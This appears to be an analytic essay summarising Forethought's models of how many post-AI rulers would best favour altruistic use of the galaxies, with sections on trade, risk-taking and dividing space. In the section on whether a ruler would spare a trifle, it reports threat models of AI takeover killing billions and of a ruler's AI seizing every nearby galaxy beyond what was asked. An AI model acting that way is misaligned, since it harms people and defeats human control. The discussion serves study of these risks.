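Forethought estimates p by multiplying three factors, each of which it gives as a range.

| What an altruist needs | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A strong commitment to using most of their resources to do the most good, as they see it | 0.1% | 50% |
| The right way of reflecting on their values, given that commitment | 10% | 50% |
| The right moral intuitions to start from, given the other two | 1% | 100% |
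| All three | 1 in a million | 1 in 4 |

The high and low ends differ by a factor of 250,000. Commitment accounts for a factor of 500, starting intuitions for 100, and reflection for only 5. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, and with rivals equally common, altruists would have an expected share of 0.5% with ten rulers and 32% with a thousand.

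Commitment is the easiest of the three to observe. Hardly anyone today gives away most of what they have, which suggests a figure well below 50%. But people today may be a poor guide to how these rulers would behave, because very few of them have more than they could use.

The range for starting intuitions is so wide because it depends on how precisely two people must agree before one counts the other's future as good. *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to expect a strict requirement. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome has the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They could still disagree about which experiences are best, and about what size and type of brain produces them most efficiently. With ordinary resources, these differences hardly matter, since both would cure the same diseases. But if each filled a galaxy with the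 minds they thought best, Forethought suspects that each might regard the other's galaxy as mostly wasted. That would make them rivals. A strict requirement therefore both lowers p and raises q, because the people who fail to meet it still want galaxies.

Someone with a less demanding standard for a good future would count many more people as altruists. Forethought's definition excludes a ruler who keeps 99% of the galaxies for private purposes and fills the other 1%, about 200 million galaxies, with happy people. For readers who would be delighted with that outcome, the relevant p is higher than any estimate based on the three factors.

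Not knowing p also changes the calculation for small groups. Suppose p could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 4, with each tenfold step in between equally likely, and that rivals are always as common as altruists. The following figures, which are not Forethought's, average the expected share over all these possibilities.

| Number of rulers | Average expected share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 6% |
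| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

The chance of at least one generous ruler is now 9% with ten rulers, compared with 2% with one. More than nine tenths of that 9% comes from cases where altruists are more common than 1 in 100, which have a probability of about a quarter. In the other three quarters of cases, even ten rulers are very unlikely to include a generous one. The argument for a handful of rulers therefore depends on altruists being fairly common. For someone confident that they are rare, the column for 1 in 10,000 is the relevant one, not this table.

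From ten rulers up to about 100,000, each tenfold increase adds roughly 9 percentage points to the benefit. Forethought reports the same pattern for its own version of the model, where the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rulers and levels off somewhere between 100,000 and a million. The result depends on rivals being at most about a thousand times as common as altruists, and at least about a thousandth as common.

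### From ten thousand to a million rulers

Forethought estimates that the best number of rulers, which it calls powerholders, is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The upper figure is about one in 8,000 of the people alive today, but even the lower one is far more than a handful. Adding people to a very small group is still worthwhile on these estimates, because the benefit grows logarithmically with the number of rulers. Going from 10 rulers to 100 does as much good as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Forethought concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is particularly important, compared with preventing more gradual concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

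The range is based on the auction model and several other considerations. Larger groups may be better at jointly paying for things everyone values slightly, and Forethought expects this benefit to keep growing until there are about a million rulers. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who would wreck the future for everybody, and adding that risk to the auction model lowers the best number of rulers to about 10,000.

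Rulers could also improve each other's values, which would raise p. A person who seized power alone, or a president with a few like-minded officials, might be surrounded by people who depended on them completely and would never argue with them. Rulers from different camps would have equals who could tell them they were wrong. Forethought thinks that most of this benefit comes from going from one ruler to between ten and a few hundred, or from one uniform group to several. For example, a joint coup by an AI company and a government might be better in this respect than a coup by either alone. This is the only benefit that arrives almost entirely within small groups. But it requires the rulers to spend time with one another, and each of them could easily retreat to powerless friends and flattering AI systems.

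A larger group might also include someone who champions a rare but important moral idea. For example, nearly everyone might care only about conscious experience, while one ruler has noticed something else of value that the rest would want to pursue if they understood it. That ruler could use AI to develop the idea and then try to persuade the others. People without power could try the same, but they might lack the AI to develop the idea, and the rulers might not take them seriously.

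Champions would be unnecessary if even one ruler were a "superreflector", Forethought's term for someone who would have AI build the strongest case for every known human value system and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so it expects no further benefit of this kind from having more than 10,000 rulers.

Forethought warns that its results are very sensitive to guesses, especially about how common altruists are. They also depend on what institutions and technology allow, such as whether huge numbers of rulers could make deals with each other. The models assume that rulers differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the world's population, which Forethought admits is least realistic for small groups, since they are likely to be close-knit. The models also leave out the unfairness of extreme concentrations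 of power, the illegitimacy of most ways of achieving them, and their tendency to select bad people. Taking all this into account, Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number of rulers is higher than the models' range.

Adding rulers can also help after the altruists' expected share has stopped rising, if moral value rises less than proportionally with that share. Suppose that p and q are equal and there are enough rulers for the expected share to have levelled off. A moderately large group might give altruists nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on who is in it, while a vast group would reliably give them close to half. If value is proportional to the altruists' share, the two are equally good on average. But if value rises with the square root of the share, a reliable half is worth 0.71 of the maximum, while an even chance of everything or nothing is worth only 0.5.

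## Why the number may not matter if rulers want everything

In the auction, an altruist with a tenth of the tokens can win half or more of the galaxies, because easily satisfied rulers spend their tokens on nearby galaxies. If all ten rulers have linear values instead, each has a use for every galaxy, so distant galaxies cost as much as near ones. The altruist then gets only a tenth of the galaxies.

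### When every ruler wants every galaxy

If every ruler is either an altruist or a rival claimant, p + q = 1. The altruists' expected share is p/(p + q) times the chance that at least one ruler wants distant galaxies. Here p/(p + q) equals p, and that chance is 1 even with a single ruler, so the expected share is p for any number of rulers.

With p at 0.1, a lone ruler has a 10% chance of being an altruist, who would take everything. A group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one altruist, but altruists in those groups hold only about 15% of the galaxies on average. Since 65% of 15% is about 10%, altruists' expected share is the same in both cases.

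Adding rulers makes little difference when rivals are common, even if some of the rulers are easily satisfied. In the table, p stays at 0.1 and q varies.

| Number of rulers | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 16% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 17% | 10% |

If half of all rulers are rivals, the second ruler adds 4 percentage points to the altruists' expected share, and all later rulers together add less than 3.

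People outside the group who hope to live on what the rulers don't use do even worse, since rulers whose wants are linear in resources use everything. A little generosity in each ruler may not help, because a ruler whose wants are all linear spends everything on the strongest want.

Rewriting the formula shows what the number of rulers still affects. Let L be the fraction of people with linear values of either kind, and A the fraction of those people who are altruists. The altruists' expected share is then

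A × [1 − (1 − L)^N]

Adding rulers changes only the part in square brackets, the chance that at least one ruler wants the distant galaxies. If nearly everyone wants them, that chance is already close to 1 with a single ruler.

So widespread linear values aren't in themselves bad for altruists. If A stays at one half while L rises from 0.2 to 1, a lone ruler's expected contribution to altruism rises from 10% to 50%, which is as much as any larger group could achieve. Altruists lose out when the additional people with linear values mostly want something else. This happens in the table as q rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and A falls from a half to a sixth.

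### Whether a ruler would spare a trifle

Everyone else needs so little that it may seem incredible for rulers with billions of galaxies to leave them nothing. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive today could run on 800 billion watts. That is about 5 millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and 2 parts in 10^35 of the light of all reachable galaxies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected this kind of reassurance in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI progress who claimed that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If such an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same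 share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and his wealth doesn't lead him to give that amount to everyone who wants it.

Arnault could easily afford a $77 gift, but Yudkowsky argues that he would also have to want to make it. Even if Arnault handed out $77 at a time at random until his money ran out, he would make only about two billion gifts. He could spend $77 on far more than two billion things, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

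Yudkowsky doesn't think humanity could buy the sunlight either. He compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77, which fails if Arnault can get the same cookie for less elsewhere. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the principle assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land, and it didn't prevent horses from being slaughtered for glue once there were cars.

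Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues that very slight concern might be enough. In his view, people care a little about what weaker creatures want, and would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources protecting them. He thinks AI systems could plausibly turn out the same way. But he has put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. An AI with a little kindness might still kill people in the fighting, or have other aims that outweighed the kindness.

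Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity could do so with very little of its resources, but he denies that anyone knows how to make an AI want this. The two therefore disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to have even slight concern for humanity, and the likelihood of such concern is also where human rulers differ most from AI.

### From AI systems to human rulers

Yudkowsky's point about size applies equally to people. A ruler with no concern for others would take Earth's sunlight no matter how many galaxies they already had, because it would still add to their resources. His point about trade also applies, since a ruler with an AI workforce could produce almost anything outsiders had to sell.

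Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI to be relentless apply less well to rulers. He argues that training AI on increasingly hard problems makes it tenacious, and that a company with an easygoing AI would go on to build a more profitable one. Nobody trains or replaces rulers in this way. But a ruler who wanted very little might still rely on an AI that pursued much more. Yudkowsky notes that a lazy person could do the least work by creating tireless servants. If a ruler asked for one planet, kept as safe as possible, their AI might put every nearby galaxy under guard.

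He also warns against inferring too much from the fact that some people seem to have no large ambitions, since nobody has ever offered them the universe. He was talking about humans, and his point supports the earlier doubt about whether people's present behaviour reveals what they would do with galaxies.

It is much harder to believe that a human ruler would have no concern at all for others. Most people have relatives, friends or a home town they would like to see survive. The comparison with Arnault is also weaker here. Billions of people could make an equally good claim to $77 from him, but rulers would face a claim from only one inhabited planet, and they could settle it once.

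A selfish ruler who could fill the reachable universe with copies of themselves would need very little concern for Earth's people to leave the Sun and its planets alone. If filling the whole reachable universe is worth 1 to the ruler, leaving the solar system alone would reduce that value by 1 part in 10^20. The ruler would do so if they valued the survival of Earth's people at more than 10^-20 on the same scale. A value of one millionth would exceed that threshold by a factor of a hundred trillion.

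The concern has to be for the people already alive, though. Suppose the ruler wanted happy people in general, with a linear want slightly weaker than the want for copies. They would give Earth nothing, because they would always value the Sun's energy more for making copies. Even a linear altruist might decide that the Sun could support far more happy minds than the eight billion already living near it. So a small, satiable concern for existing people could protect Earth when a much larger linear concern for people in general would not.

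Human concern also varies from person to person, and a small group may be unrepresentative. One reader commenting on *On Eating the Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong about dismantling the Sun for its resources, predicted that humanity probably wouldn't do it, because under any roughly democratic system most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies. The reader gave a fanatical dictatorship as an example of how it might happen anyway. This argument is reassuring about humanity as a whole, but much less so about a handful of rulers whom nobody can overrule.

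### Selling what a satiable ruler doesn't want

The argument would be much weaker if linear values were rare and stayed rare. But satiable rulers may trade most of their resources to rulers with linear values, as Forethought expects.

Suppose ten rulers each begin with a tenth of every region of space, and two have linear values. Those two own 20 of the hundred nearest galaxies, while the eight satiable rulers own 16 billion distant ones. A linear ruler gains from any swap that brings more than one distant galaxy for each near one. A satiable ruler who wants more space near home gains from giving up any number of distant galaxies for a near one. Both sides would therefore accept any exchange rate between 1 and 800 million distant galaxies for each near galaxy.

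But satiable rulers may not want more space near home. They might already have all the planets they could use, and the linear rulers have only 20 nearby galaxies to offer. More plausibly, satiable rulers would ask for safety in return. A ruler who is content with the Milky Way still has to worry about neighbours who own everything around it, and might insist on inspections or limits on weapons.

Sellers could also set conditions on how the buyer uses the galaxies. A rival offered 16 billion galaxies on condition of causing no suffering there would probably accept, even if complying meant giving up 1% of what the galaxies produced. A seller who has everything they want for themselves has little use for a higher bid, so even a faint preference for the altruist's plans over the rival's could decide who gets the galaxies. A seller without any such preference might not bother to sell, and would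 leave the galaxies to whoever got there first.

Timing would also affect the price. Forethought points out that someone with both satiable and linear wants is easiest to please while still fairly poor. They might sell a distant galaxy for comforts they lack today, but once they were very rich they would want the galaxy itself. Rulers who sold early could therefore lose resources they would later have fought to keep.

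Sale is the most convincing way for linear values to gain ground, because it needs no long competition and works in a group of any size. But it supports only part of the opposing argument. Sales would leave few galaxies unclaimed, but they would also let a single altruist get far more than an equal share in the auction, and the number of rulers still affects whether there is an altruist to buy. The number stops mattering only if the rulers themselves come to have linear values, for instance after long reflection or once they have satisfied their other wants.

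### Taking larger risks

A ruler with linear values will accept any gamble that raises their expected resources, including the riskier claims on distant space that satiable rulers turn down. If such gambles usually succeed, rulers with linear values will end up with more resources than cautious ones.

Whether they do depends on what happens when they lose a gamble. If a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and otherwise loses it, a ruler with linear values stakes everything every round, because this gives the highest expected total. After ten rounds, they have a 0.6% chance of having won every time and holding 1,024 times what they started with. Otherwise they have nothing. A ruler with logarithmic values stakes a fifth of their resources each round, and is 22% richer after six wins and four losses.

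If a thousand linear rulers took separate bets like this, about six would survive, and together they would own over six times as much as all thousand started with. With only three linear rulers, there would be a 98% chance that all three lost everything. So among a handful of rulers, such bets are more likely to eliminate linear values than to spread them.

The mathematician J. L. Kelly showed in 1956 that a person with logarithmic values would choose the strategy that builds the most wealth in the long run. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023) applies this to a market of investors with different beliefs. When the investors are risk-neutral, meaning their values are linear in wealth, most of the wealth ends up with those who are too pessimistic, because pessimism stops them from betting as recklessly as their values would otherwise lead them to.

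Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, found that when risks strike a whole population at once, the population grows fastest in the long run if its members differ in their attitudes to risk. In their approximation, the exponent that measures how quickly extra resources lose value is spread evenly between 0 and 2, with linear values at 0 and logarithmic values at 1.

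Claims on distant galaxies might be less risky. If whether aliens occupied one galaxy were independent of whether they occupied any other, a ruler with a billion claims could predict almost exactly how many of those galaxies were empty. A ruler with linear values would then have little chance of being ruined, but a ruler with logarithmic values would also be willing to buy. Only rulers with no use for more galaxies would not buy, and they would probably have sold their claims anyway.

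### Reinvesting for longer

A ruler who wants to end up with as much as possible has reason to delay spending. Suppose two rulers start with equal resources that earn 5% a year. One reinvests all of the income, while the other spends half. After a century, the first ruler owns 92% of their combined resources. Forethought makes a similar point about altruists, who may save more than others because they care about people in the distant future as well as themselves.

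Blume and Easley (2006) studied which investors survive this kind of competition in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* They found that in economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, long-run survival depended only on how much weight people gave to the future and how accurate their beliefs were, and not on their appetite for risk. With incomplete markets, the shape of people's utility functions could also matter.

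Growth can also change the result. According to *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), the investor who is, in effect, less averse to risk survives in a growing economy. This favours linear values while rulers are still settling space. But one rule may not hold everywhere. In *Market Selection* (2009), Kogan, Ross and colleagues proved that markets eliminate poor forecasters if total resources or people's aversion to risk stay within limits, and found that the result doesn't extend far beyond those cases.

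All of this concerns investors who always want more, so it applies poorly to rulers who want only a fixed amount. A ruler who wants one planet and receives a galaxy's income will spend almost none of it. Unless the ruler gives the rest away, an AI manager could reinvest it, and the ruler might keep up with linear rivals without meaning to.

Linear values don't imply patience, either. A linear ruler who cared much less about next year than this year would spend everything at once if the return on saving were too low. Forethought notes that people who give full weight to the future could be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology. Reinvestment therefore gives altruists no advantage over equally patient rivals.

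This kind of competition also takes time. If rulers permanently divided the galaxies soon after taking power, none could later gain a larger share at another's expense by saving more. Forethought raises the same objection to the hope that patient altruists will win in the end, because the most important decisions may be made before they do.

### What the argument depends on

The number of rulers loses its importance only if most of them have linear values. If a fifth of people have linear values, going from one ruler to five multiplies the altruists' expected share by 3.4. If half do, it still nearly doubles the share. The increase falls to 25% if four in five people have linear values, and to 11% if nine in ten do. None of the three kinds of selection shows that so many rulers would want everything, since each mainly affects how resources move between rulers.

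Their aims must also be incompatible. An altruist who cared about happiness wherever it occurred might consider a galaxy full of happy copies of a rival fairly good. If it were worth 30% as much as a galaxy of the altruist's own, and one ruler in ten were an altruist, the expected value of the future would be 37% of the maximum instead of 10%. If rulers never made deals, it would still be 37% for any number of them. But two rulers with partly compatible aims might find a use for the galaxies that suited both, which would be a new reason to have more than one ruler.

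The last assumption is about the altruist's share. If ten linear rulers split the reachable galaxies equally, a lone altruist among them gets about two billion. Someone who values the future in proportion to what altruists control will think a guaranteed tenth no better than a one-in-ten chance of everything, so the number of rulers makes no difference to them. The people on Earth need much less. A tenth of the reachable galaxies gives off as much light as 10^19 Suns, and having ten rulers instead of one raises the chance that an altruist is there to share it from 10% to 65%. For these people, the number of rulers stops mattering only if rivals can take the altruist's galaxies.

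## What share reaches everyone else, and whether it is enough

How the rulers divide up space affects both how many galaxies an altruist holds and whether rivals can take them. People outside the group also need a way to get their share, and it matters whether a ruler gives it to them or just doesn't claim it.

### Leaving a galaxy and giving one

Easily satisfied rulers would leave most galaxies unclaimed. To use one, people on Earth would need a ship to reach it and AI that can build an industry there, and the rulers control both. An unclaimed galaxy therefore benefits people without power only if some ruler gives them the galaxy and the means to use it, or if all the rulers let them go and take it.

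Adding rulers makes a gift more likely, because only one ruler has to be willing to give, but it makes free passage less likely, because every ruler has to allow it. Suppose one ruler in ten would give galaxies away, one in ten would stop outsiders from having any, and the rest would do neither.

| Number of rulers | At least one would give | None would stop outsiders | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
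| 5 | 41% | 59% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If an obstructive ruler can also block other rulers' gifts, the last column gives the chance that a gift gets through. That chance peaks at 27% with six rulers and falls as the group grows further. If rulers can't block each other's gifts, only the chance that at least one ruler is a giver matters, and it keeps rising as the group grows.

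An easily satisfied ruler who doesn't want the galaxies might still stop people from settling them, because settlers with a galaxy's energy could come back as an army. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce property rights wherever the probe settled and stop anyone there from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. This might give the ruler less reason to fear letting people leave.

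Gifts also last only as long as someone enforces them. Some commentators expect today's property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, so that shares in an AI company might one day buy moons and galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* dismisses this as a failure of imagination. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone would go on respecting private property at that scale, and quotes Yudkowsky, who compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. He was talking about AI that doesn't care about human law. AI that obeyed the rulers would enforce whichever claims they wanted, so an outsider who owned a galaxy would keep it only as long as the rulers allowed.

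Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* takes a more relaxed view, describing capture by oligarchs as "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between total annihilation and limitless plenty. This implies that such capture is unlikely, but doesn't explain how people living under it would get a share.

### Five ways to divide the galaxies

Suppose five rulers are equally powerful and one of them is an altruist. The table shows roughly what the altruist gets under five rules, depending on whether the other four are easily satisfied or rivals with linear values.

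| Rule | Other four easily satisfied | Other four linear rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protected shares, without trade | 20% | 20% |
| Auction with equal budgets | Nearly everything | 20% |
| Majority vote | Nearly everything, or nothing if three object | A third or nothing, 20% on average |
| Unanimous consent | Nearly everything, if nobody objects | 20%, or nothing if a rival wants space left empty |
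| Seizure by whoever arrives first | Nearly everything | 20% on average, minus what the race wastes |

With equal protected shares, each ruler receives a fifth of the galaxies and cannot lose or trade them. The altruist gets 4 billion galaxies whatever the others want. But if the others are easily satisfied, almost all of the remaining 16 billion go to waste. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* raises this objection to dividing space equally among everyone alive and leaving little scope for trade, and adds that some people would squander their galaxies or use them for harm.

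Protection would also be difficult. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so news of a theft there would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a fleet would need at least as long to get there. Forethought concludes that a system of property rights would have to prevent violations, since nobody could punish them afterwards. Every inhabited star system would need an enforcer that nobody could challenge and that never failed. Nobody can build anything that reliable today, though backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties might eventually make it possible. Whoever wrote the enforcer's rules would have enormous power, so the rulers would have to agree on them before the first ship left.

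An altruistic ruler does as well under an auction as under protected shares if the other rulers are rivals, and far better if they are easily satisfied. If rulers could sell their protected shares, the result would be much the same as under an auction.

A majority vote is riskier. An altruist among easily satisfied rulers needs two more votes, and might win them by giving up no more than a claim to some nearby galaxies. But any three rulers who disliked the altruist's plans could forbid them. Forethought also points out that voting can reward people for showing loyalty to their own side, so a ruler might oppose the altruist just to please allies.

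Three linear rivals could vote to split everything among themselves and leave the altruist with nothing. The altruist could break up this coalition by offering two of its members more than a third each, but whoever lost out could then do the same to the new coalition, so no division is stable. If every possible trio is equally likely to win and its members share equally, the altruist has a 60% chance of getting a third and a 40% chance of getting nothing, for an average of 20%.

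If any ruler can veto a division, the result depends on what happens when they fail to agree. If they would fight, each can compare a proposed deal with its chances in the fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example in which two equally matched groups race to build the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to eliminate them because they are full of suffering. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so it expects 50 from the contest and has no reason to accept a deal worth less. With five equally matched rulers, each would expect 20, so the altruist could hold out for a deal worth a fifth as much to it as victory.

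If space instead had to stay empty until all five agreed, most linear rulers would be keen to settle, because they would get nothing they want until then. But a rival who wants space kept pristine could refuse for ever, leaving the altruist with nothing. Larger groups are more likely to include such a person. If one ruler in twenty felt this way, a group of five would have a 77% chance of avoiding such a veto, and a group of fifty would have an 8% chance.

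Seizing resources in space works for an altruist whose fellow rulers stay at home, but an altruist with rivals needs ships as fast as theirs. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) considers how much carrying what it needed to build a good society would slow a probe down. Any probe that copies itself from star to star already needs AI and large databases to construct more probes and launch equipment. Adding instructions for building a good society later would increase that load only a little.

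Setting off first is less of an advantage than it seems. If one fleet leaves T years before another and travels at speed v₁, and the second travels at a higher speed v₂, the second overtakes it after

T × v₁v₂/(v₂ − v₁)

light years, with both speeds as fractions of the speed of light. A fleet at 99% of the speed of light that leaves ten years late overtakes one at 90% after 99 light years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so the late fleet would reach nearly everything first. Yet once the fastest ships are close to the speed of light, nobody can gain much by waiting for better ones. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether the first mover would have a lasting advantage, partly because followers might develop faster probes and partly because nobody knows whether stars and galaxies are easier to defend than to attack.

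If five rivals were equally likely to be the fastest and the fastest took nearly everything, the altruist would have a one in five chance of winning. But Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns that competitors might burn most of a star's energy to launch more or faster probes. This may not be feasible, but in the worst case much of the value of space would be lost, and the winners would be "locusts" who only wanted to acquire and consume. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and the rest later, in successive shells. This would postpone most of the decision, but somebody would still have to stop early settlers from going further.

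When the other rulers value resources linearly, the altruist gets a fifth of the galaxies on average under any rule that treats the rulers alike and wastes nothing, because being an altruist is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. The choice of rule matters most when the other rulers are easily satisfied. In that case, a ban on trade deprives the altruist of about four fifths of the galaxies.

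### The same average with a different spread

If N rulers hold equal protected shares of the galaxies and K of them are altruists, the altruists hold K/N of the galaxies. If each ruler has probability p of being an altruist, K is pN on average, so the altruists' expected share is p for every N, whatever the other rulers want. This is true even if the rulers resemble one another. For example, if ten rulers all think alike, there is a probability p that all ten are altruists and otherwise none are, so the expected share is still p.

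The number of rulers changes only how far the actual share is likely to be from p. If the values of N rulers are independent, the standard deviation of the share is √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is 0.1, that is 30 percentage points with one ruler, 13 with five and 3 with a hundred. Altruists get everything or nothing with one ruler, but can also get a share in between with five.

| Altruists among five rulers | Chance | Altruists' share |
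|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 0% |
| One | 32.8% | 20% |
| Two | 7.3% | 40% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 60% or more |

Whether five rulers are better than one therefore depends on how much a partial share is worth. On a linear view, a fifth of the galaxies is worth a fifth of the best outcome. If value grows with the square root of the share, a fifth is worth 45%. Other views might be fully satisfied once altruists had a fifth of the galaxies, or even a single galaxy. The table gives the average value of the outcome on each view when p is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome.

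| How someone values the altruists' share | 1 ruler | 5 rulers | 10 rulers | 100 rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| By its square root | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| A fifth is enough, and less is worth nothing | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| One galaxy is enough | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | Nearly 1 |

For someone who needs altruists to have a fifth of the galaxies, five is the best number of rulers. Adding a sixth would cut the chance of success from 41% to 11%, because each ruler would then hold only a sixth of the galaxies and at least two would have to be altruists. A hundred rulers would almost never include the twenty altruists needed. Someone who needs only one galaxy keeps gaining from extra rulers, since even a very small share is enough.

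Adding rulers never lowers the average value if value is a concave function of the altruists' share, such as its square root. The requirement of a fifth breaks this condition, because value jumps from nothing to its maximum when the share reaches a fifth. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* similarly says that the case for having many rulers is probably stronger if the correct moral view has diminishing returns to resources.

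### How much is enough

The last row is probably closer to most people's view than the first. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it. They are happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. All of this would fit within the solar system. If that is about as good as a future could be, one altruist with a tiny protected share could achieve most of what matters, provided they were willing to build it.

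We can measure how good someone thinks this future is by asking what gamble they would accept in its place. Someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and an 80% chance of the best achievable future, with extinction otherwise, values the utopia at 0.8 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) acknowledges the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. On that intuition, the utopia is worth more than 0.001. On a linear view, it is worth far less, since even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible.

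Some people think a small share isn't enough even for those now alive. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that the stakes are how long people live rather than how large their mansions are. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could support about a thousand times as many years of experience. Each extra year of life might be worth as much as the one before it, even if each extra room in a house is not.

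But the Sun's lifetime output, shared equally, could support each of today's eight billion people for about 10^23 years at present rates of energy use. People would feel deprived only if they cared about the difference between 10^23 and 10^33 years. Informal polls reported in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggest that few people value later years nearly as much as earlier ones. Most respondents would refuse a coin flip between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though perhaps only because they don't want to die.

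MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a flourishing solar system or galaxy would probably still miss most of the value that humanity could achieve. Part of their argument is that if the value of a future is the product of several factors, one bad factor can ruin it. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. A future could have freedom, peace and plenty but treat digital minds as property, or fill space with lives that lack whatever makes a life good, and the people in it might never notice the mistake.

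On linear views, a near-best future must use almost all reachable resources in close to the best possible way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most uses of resources fall far short of the best ones. Some human experiences do seem far more valuable than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey, more than half of respondents said the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. An altruist who chose a mediocre use for a fifth of the galaxies might therefore achieve much less than a fifth of the possible value.

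This evidence is weak, since memories of rapture reveal little about minds that don't exist yet. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open the more extreme claim that the best uses of resources are typically over a thousand times better than other beneficial uses. It notes that sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and that some pleasures may do so too. But evolution had more reason to give people terrible pain than comparable joy, because an animal can lose its life in minutes but can't gain anything as important so quickly. Minds designed for joy might therefore feel it far more intensely than humans do.

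MacAskill and Moorhouse think the obvious reply to the argument about scale, that value has a ceiling and common-sense utopia comes close to it, is harder to defend than it looks. In the first case they consider, the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Anything humanity adds would then be a small change to a huge total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. For example, suppose value follows the bounded function x/(x + K), and aliens already have a thousand times as much welfare as humanity could ever add, which puts the total halfway to the ceiling. The last galaxy humanity settles would then add only about 0.1% less value than the first, so someone with this view would want more galaxies almost as steadily as someone with a linear view.

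The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. This avoids the problem of the aliens, but the view still needs a way to combine good things with bad ones. Suppose it scores the two separately, each on a curve that flattens, and one solar system of flourishing gets more than halfway to the ceiling. If bad things follow the same curve, one solar system of misery subtracts more than half of the maximum score. A civilisation that filled 10^22 star systems with good lives and only one with suffering would then score less than half of the maximum. The altruist could reach the ceiling for good things with a tiny share, but would still lose more than half of that value if a neighbour filled one solar system with misery.

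A great future is easier to achieve on a view that subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the curve, but this view has an odd result. A million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make this a mostly great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that views on which a great future is easy to achieve are rare and not very plausible.

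The difficulty with their case is that linear views have consequences that seem at least as strange. Someone who holds one must prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The problems with setting a ceiling on value don't make that choice much easier to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, and they consider how to act when unsure which view is right. In one of their examples, a person gives equal credence to three views, one linear view that scores the utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded views that score it at 0.8, so the utopia's average score is 0.53.

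This average depends on scoring the best achievable future at 1 on every view, a method MacAskill and Moorhouse reject. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the linear view's weight by the same factor in decisions about benefits of a fixed size. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more plausible methods give more weight to linear views when choosing between futures better than extinction.

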